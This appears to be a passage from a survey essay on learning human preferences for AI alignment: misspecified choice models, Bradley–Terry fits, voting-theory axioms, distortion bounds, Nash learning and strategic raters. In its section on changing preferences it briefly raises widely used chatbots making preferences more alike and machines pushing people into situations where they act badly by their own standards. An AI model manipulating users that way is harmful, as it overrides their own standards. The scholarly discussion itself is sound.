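Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the planner that always picks the worst option. It does not distinguish between the first two rows of the table, because Ana does better than chance in both. To tell those apart, an analyst needs a list of the mistakes she might make, such as the naive and sophisticated planning that Evans and colleagues model, and how well the method works depends on how good that list is.

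An analyst can also study people's mistakes where the goal is known, as in the delivery task, and assume that they make the same mistakes elsewhere. This replaces a guess about how people plan with a measurement. But the assumption that mistakes carry over is a strong one, because a game about a van's profits would not reveal Ana's weakness for donuts.

An analyst could also ask Ana. If she says she regrets the donuts, most people would take that as good evidence for the second row. But her words are also behaviour, and to use them the analyst must assume that she is sincere and that her reflective judgement counts for more than her impulses. I find both assumptions reasonable in this case, but the second is a judgement about which of the preferences Ana has at different times of day should count.

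*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates goals and mistakes together. It fits a utility function over a player's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also estimates how much the player discounts the future, how often the player looks only one step ahead, how consistently the player picks the best option, and how prone the player is to repeating itself or choosing at random. The players are language models playing three games about shared resources under 24 different personas.

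The joint model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others, while preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help. These results are encouraging, but people may make mistakes that are not on the list, and some of the listed mistakes are hard to tell apart. For example, a player that ignores the future entirely behaves just like one that always looks a single step ahead.

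Good predictions alone would not prove that such a model has found the goal. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, trained networks to predict simulated players whose decision rules were known. In one case, the players chose at random 10% of the time, and their other choices depended on past rewards. When Xie replaced the recorded rewards with another player's, the true rule's average loss rose by 2.07, but a fine-tuned language model's rose by only 0.19. Anyone who used the language model to explain the players' choices would have badly underestimated how much rewards affected them.

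### What a wrong choice model costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. For example, under the logit rule, an option chosen over another 99.9% of the time has a reward 6.9 higher, while one chosen 99.99% of the time has a reward 9.2 higher, so an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point changes the inferred gap by 2.3. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

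In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased people and found that treating their biases as random noise could produce worse results than ignoring their behaviour and relying on prior beliefs. A learner with a correct model of the bias, however, could infer more about the reward from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. For example, a rational walker would go straight to the café whether it was slightly better or far better, while Ana's detour to the donut shop puts an upper limit on how much better the café can be.

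In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study the case where no set of scores can reproduce people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned goal therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect.

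*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that mistakes that depend on which responses are compared can reverse a ranking, even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. The last figure is low because C is fluent and its flaw is hard to see beside A.

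In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add across pairs. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so A should beat C with log-odds of 2.4, or 92% of the time. No scores fit the raters' choices on all three pairs. If the pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are 0 for C, 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The algorithm then ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the algorithm ranks A first.

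Standard methods treat an even split between raters as a sign that two responses are about equally good, but Xing notes that the raters may instead have missed a large difference. They may miss a subtle error in a plausible answer, for example, which is where a developer most needs their feedback. Comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from how much attention they pay and which superficial features they favour by default. Inattention also increases the number of comparisons needed to find out which response is better. When attention is already low, cutting it to a tenth increases that number about a hundredfold.

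In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Xing found more of this cyclic inconsistency than chance would explain. This is evidence against explaining the votes with a single score for each chatbot. Inattention may be the cause, but voters with different tastes can also produce cycles. Response times and eye movements could help identify the cause. In data from a perceptual task, Xing found that they add information beyond the choices themselves.

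Getting only the shape of the noise wrong seems to cause smaller errors. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), assuming logistic noise when the true noise had another distribution biased one item's score by more than 0.16, but the estimated effects of the items' features stayed unbiased. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the curve that links score gaps to choice probabilities rather than assuming it, which improved rankings in most of its tests. An estimated curve still cannot fit Xing's example, where the same gap in value produces different choice probabilities for different pairs.

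### Preferences that depend on the question

All of these corrections assume a stable goal behind the mistakes. Some psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for ordinary goods. If Ana would pay $10 for a box of chocolates after seeing a low number and $20 after seeing a high one, more data would give us precise estimates of both figures without showing which is her real valuation.

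People can also answer a question differently when they know its purpose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. People who knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers, even if they would never face that AI. Many continued to do so in a later session that involved no training.

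This may be a distortion, because an algorithm that used these responses to predict ordinary behaviour would overestimate how often people reject bad offers. Or the participants may have answered a different question, about how a machine ought to behave, and the developer may prefer that answer. The experiment therefore casts doubt on whether either set of responses can be called people's true preferences.

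Preferences also change with time and experience. If Ana becomes a vegetarian halfway through data collection, and goes from choosing the meat dish in 88% of comparisons to choosing it in 12%, an algorithm that pools her answers will estimate that she is indifferent. The trained machine may itself cause the change. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that widely used chatbots could make people's preferences more alike. To detect one kind of manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest testing whether a machine pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own standards. A delivery robot that walks Ana past the donut shop would fail this test. But applying the test requires knowing Ana's standards, which the machine was supposed to learn from her feedback.

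In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, that some values cannot be compared on a single scale, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A medical assistant, for example, would follow standards of good care, even where patients would rate reassurance more highly. Lambert and colleagues also doubt that alignment can rely so heavily on preferences, and ask developers to state and examine the assumptions inherited from economics.

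Economists are familiar with most of these criticisms and usually answer that a choice model is an approximation, to be judged by how well it predicts and replaced when a better one is found. Ghaderi and colleagues accept that real choices rarely satisfy the usual axioms and see the analyst's task as finding the model that best approximates those choices. If context affects choices in a regular way, the analyst can include it in the model as a variable, like price or travel time. McFadden's advice to ask about realistic, familiar options follows the same approach.

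This is a good answer for someone forecasting bus ridership. Likewise, a chocolate seller only needs to predict what Ana will pay after seeing each number. But a machine that spends her money has to settle on one price, so someone must decide which of her answers it should follow. Replacing preferences with agreed standards does not avoid that decision, because the way the question is put will also influence the people who negotiate the standards.

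## Combining the feedback of people who disagree

Someone must also decide whose answers to follow when people disagree with each other. Developers usually pool the answers of many raters and fit one reward function to them. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. Every rater compares every pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 |
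| A against C | 3 to 2 |
| B against C | 5 to 0 |

A wins a majority against each rival. But B has the most wins in total (B has 7, A has 6 and C has 2), and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but the actual share is 60%.

This happens because maximum likelihood adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so if every pair appears equally often, the order of the scores matches the order of total wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so the totals are again 7, 6 and 2.

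Without C, A would come first by 3 votes to 2. Whether A beats B therefore depends on C, which nobody ranks first. The result also depends on how often the developer shows each pair, as in Xing's example of inattentive raters.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* the general result that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count across all hidden contexts. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. The proof assumes that every option has its own freely adjustable score and that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random.

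In their main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from richer families. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest. If 80% of users are in the majority and everyone answers without error, users reject the information in 80% of comparisons, even if it has the highest average utility.

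An option's Borda count is the share of alternatives it beats for each person, averaged over everyone. This ignores how much people care, so an option far above the rest scores no better than one just above them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities for each option vary independently around its average, with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. This condition fails here because opinions about the grant information vary much more than opinions about most responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

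### Tests from voting theory

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge reward learning by two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that ranking.

The example with five raters violates the second axiom, which requires the order A, B, C. Pareto optimality holds as long as every option has its own score, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has more wins. But a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it computes rewards from features. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with cross-entropy, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both axioms.

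Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler explanation of how a fitted model can contradict a unanimous preference. For example, suppose a rater values accuracy ten times as much as friendliness. Response A is friendlier than B by 1 unit. Response C is 0.01 less friendly than B and 0.01 more accurate, so the rater prefers C to B. If the two feature weights have a fixed total size, the best fit puts nearly all of it on friendliness, because the comparisons with A involve a gap a hundred times as large as the one between B and C. The model then ranks B above C. Disagreement between raters limits the weights in a similar way, since large weights increase the loss from errors wherever raters disagree.

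More flexible reward functions do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, and that small neural networks with one hidden layer can violate Pareto optimality. They also show that better data can restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards in an idealised case where the differences between paired responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions, though majority consistency can still fail.

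Another remedy is to use a different rule, such as Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by a majority. Ge and colleagues adapt it to linear rewards. They fill the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring option that some linear reward could place there without overruling a unanimous preference. Their method satisfies both axioms if each person's ranking can be represented by some linear reward. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, remove that condition by adding a correction to each option's reward and keeping the corrections small. The corrections do not carry over to new responses, but the linear part does. On one real dataset, the linear part violated the axioms 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

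Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why standard training succeeds in practice despite failing such basic tests. Usually at most one person labels each pair, so every recorded vote is unanimous, and the fit then puts first any response that beats all others in the data. When several people label a pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with the majority's choice before fitting. This amounts to Copeland's rule and would put A first in the opening example.

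Their result concerns majorities among the recorded labels, which may differ from majorities in the population. Suppose one of the five raters, chosen at random, labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. The fit follows the labels each time, but one label per pair is not enough to establish that most people prefer A.

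### How much average utility is lost

A majority can also be wrong by a utilitarian standard, as the grant example shows. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by the logit rule, with utility gaps multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data.

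If each person answers only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The grant example shows where it comes from. Let β be 5, and suppose just under 20% of users value the grant information at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority choose the information over another response 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also splits evenly, so no method can pick out the information from these comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other response. The logit curve flattens for large utility gaps, so a preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%.

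Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. If the chatbot may move any distance from its reference model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the limit, or 6.4 for β = 5. If it must stay close, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the proof of this exponential growth, most comparisons involve a popular response that the chatbot can hardly ever produce, so it effectively chooses between two others that nearly always lose to the popular one. Nearly everyone prefers the first of these two to the second, but a tiny minority loves the second. The second therefore beats the popular response slightly more often, and RLHF gives it the higher score.

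These bounds depend on comparing utilities between people. Choices alone do not allow this, so the model gives everyone the same β and the same range of utilities. If the students who need the grant merely answer more carefully than the others, part of the lost utility is an artefact of that assumption. Dropping the logit rule makes the bounds worse. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no voting rule that always picks a single winner has bounded distortion if utilities are unrestricted.

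### Modelling the differences between people

Economists usually handle varied tastes with a mixed logit model, in which each person follows the logit rule with their own utilities. The predicted share of people choosing an option is the average of their individual probabilities of choosing it. In a latent-class version, people belong to a few unobserved groups whose members share the same utilities. The analyst has to assume the number of groups or the form of the distribution of utilities.

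Models that account for disagreement between people need several answers from each person. With one anonymous answer per person, an even split looks the same whether everyone is indifferent or two groups are opposed. A second answer to the same question would help distinguish these cases, because it would always match the first if the groups are firmly opposed, but only half the time if everyone is indifferent. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that platforms may struggle to get repeated comparisons from the same user.

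After finding the groups, a developer must still decide how to treat them. The developer can maximise average utility, or the utility of the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Either choice requires utilities that are comparable across groups. If a user's groups are known, the chatbot can also respond differently to each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap and each person answers only one comparison. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treats everyone alike. However, the developer has to specify the groups in advance.

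Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each response a distribution of possible utilities. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another fits probabilities for a fixed list of utility levels. The developer can take a wide distribution as a warning that people disagree or that raters judged by different standards.

They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The second version did so for 32% when it used average scores, but for only 13% when it scored responses by the low end of their distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from using the low end, which would also penalise the grant information, about which people disagree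 for good reasons. The method also treats the utilities of two compared responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both.

### Solutions without a single utility function

Suppose a third of raters rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, even though each rater is consistent.

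Game theory can combine preferences without scores. Two players each choose an option, and the first player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's option minus the share who prefer the second's. The minimax winner is a strategy, possibly random, that does at least as well as any opponent on average. It picks each option a third of the time in the cycle and always picks A in the opening example. Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to chatbots but keeps both players close to the reference model.

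Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee with one answer per person. This holds whichever pairs the developer shows and however close the chatbot has to stay to the reference model. The opponent in the game could play the policy with the highest average utility, so the average utility of a strategy that no opponent beats can't be too far below that policy's. But Nash learning can't measure how much people care. If everyone answered without error, a chatbot trained this way would never show the grant information, because 80% of users prefer something else.

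Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the approach to tasks with many steps. The obvious way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can play against itself, because the game is symmetric:

1. The policy produces several trajectories.
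2. A person or a trained preference model compares them in pairs.
3. Each trajectory's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy, and the process repeats.

The average of the policies approaches a minimax winner. If a reward function explains people's preferences, the minimax winner is also the best policy for that reward. On simulated control tasks, the method needed fewer samples than methods that use a reward model. It also handled the goal of earning as much as possible in the first three quarters of a run without exceeding a limit in the last quarter, which no Markov reward on the original states could express. However, the method needs new comparisons throughout training, so in practice a model will often replace the raters.

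### Incentives to misreport

Raters who know how a developer combines their answers may gain by lying. In the opening example, B wins with 7 points. If two of the three people who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage to a method that maximises estimated average utility. In one example with two raters, the first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Action A has half a unit of each feature, and action B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both raters answer honestly, the algorithm picks A, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater answers as if she hated feature 2, her reported dislike cancels the second rater's liking. The algorithm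 then picks B, which gives the first rater 0.75 and the second nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any method under which no rater can ever gain by giving dishonest feedback may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method either follows one fixed rater or only ever chooses between two fixed options.

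They therefore settle for limiting how much a rater can gain by lying. Their algorithm fits a separate linear reward function to each rater's answers and takes the median weight for each feature, so one rater with extreme answers can move the result only slightly. The algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, given the statistical uncertainty. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per rater, and the policy approaches the best one as both n and the number of raters grow.

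These guarantees rely on the strong assumption that policies can achieve any combination of feature levels within their ranges. The assumption fails if, for example, a car can drive faster only by driving less safely, and people have the most reason to exaggerate when they face such trade-offs.

### From single responses to sequences

Most of this theory concerns single choices:

| Result | Options in the proof |
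|---|---|
| Pooled fits follow the Borda count (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | A finite set, each with its own score |
| Fits violate voting axioms (Ge and colleagues; Hollender and Kraiczy) | Single responses described by features |
| Distortion bounds (Gölz and colleagues; Brodkey and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt |
| Self-play finds a minimax winner (Swamy and colleagues) | Trajectories in an MDP |
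| Limits on gains from lying (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Single responses and trajectories in an MDP |

The Borda result would apply to trajectories if each one had its own score, but the usual models add up rewards over steps. A trajectory's total reward is then a weighted sum of the number of times each state-action pair occurs in it, which is the linear setting of Ge and colleagues with those counts as the features. A fitted reward function could therefore rank a trajectory above one that everyone prefers to it. However, Ge and colleagues choose the features freely in their proof, so it does not show how often this would happen in a real task.

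*Policy Aggregation* (2024) starts with a separate reward function for each person in an MDP and has people vote on policies. There are infinitely many policies, so voting rules that count options do not work directly. The method represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The set of policies then forms a geometric shape, and the method measures volumes in that shape instead of counting policies. Each vote uses only a person's ranking of policies, so the method does not need to compare how strongly different people feel.

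Pitis proved that when people discount the future at different rates, there may be no Markov reward that represents their combined goals. Self-play avoids this problem because it uses only comparisons of whole trajectories, though this feedback is coarse.
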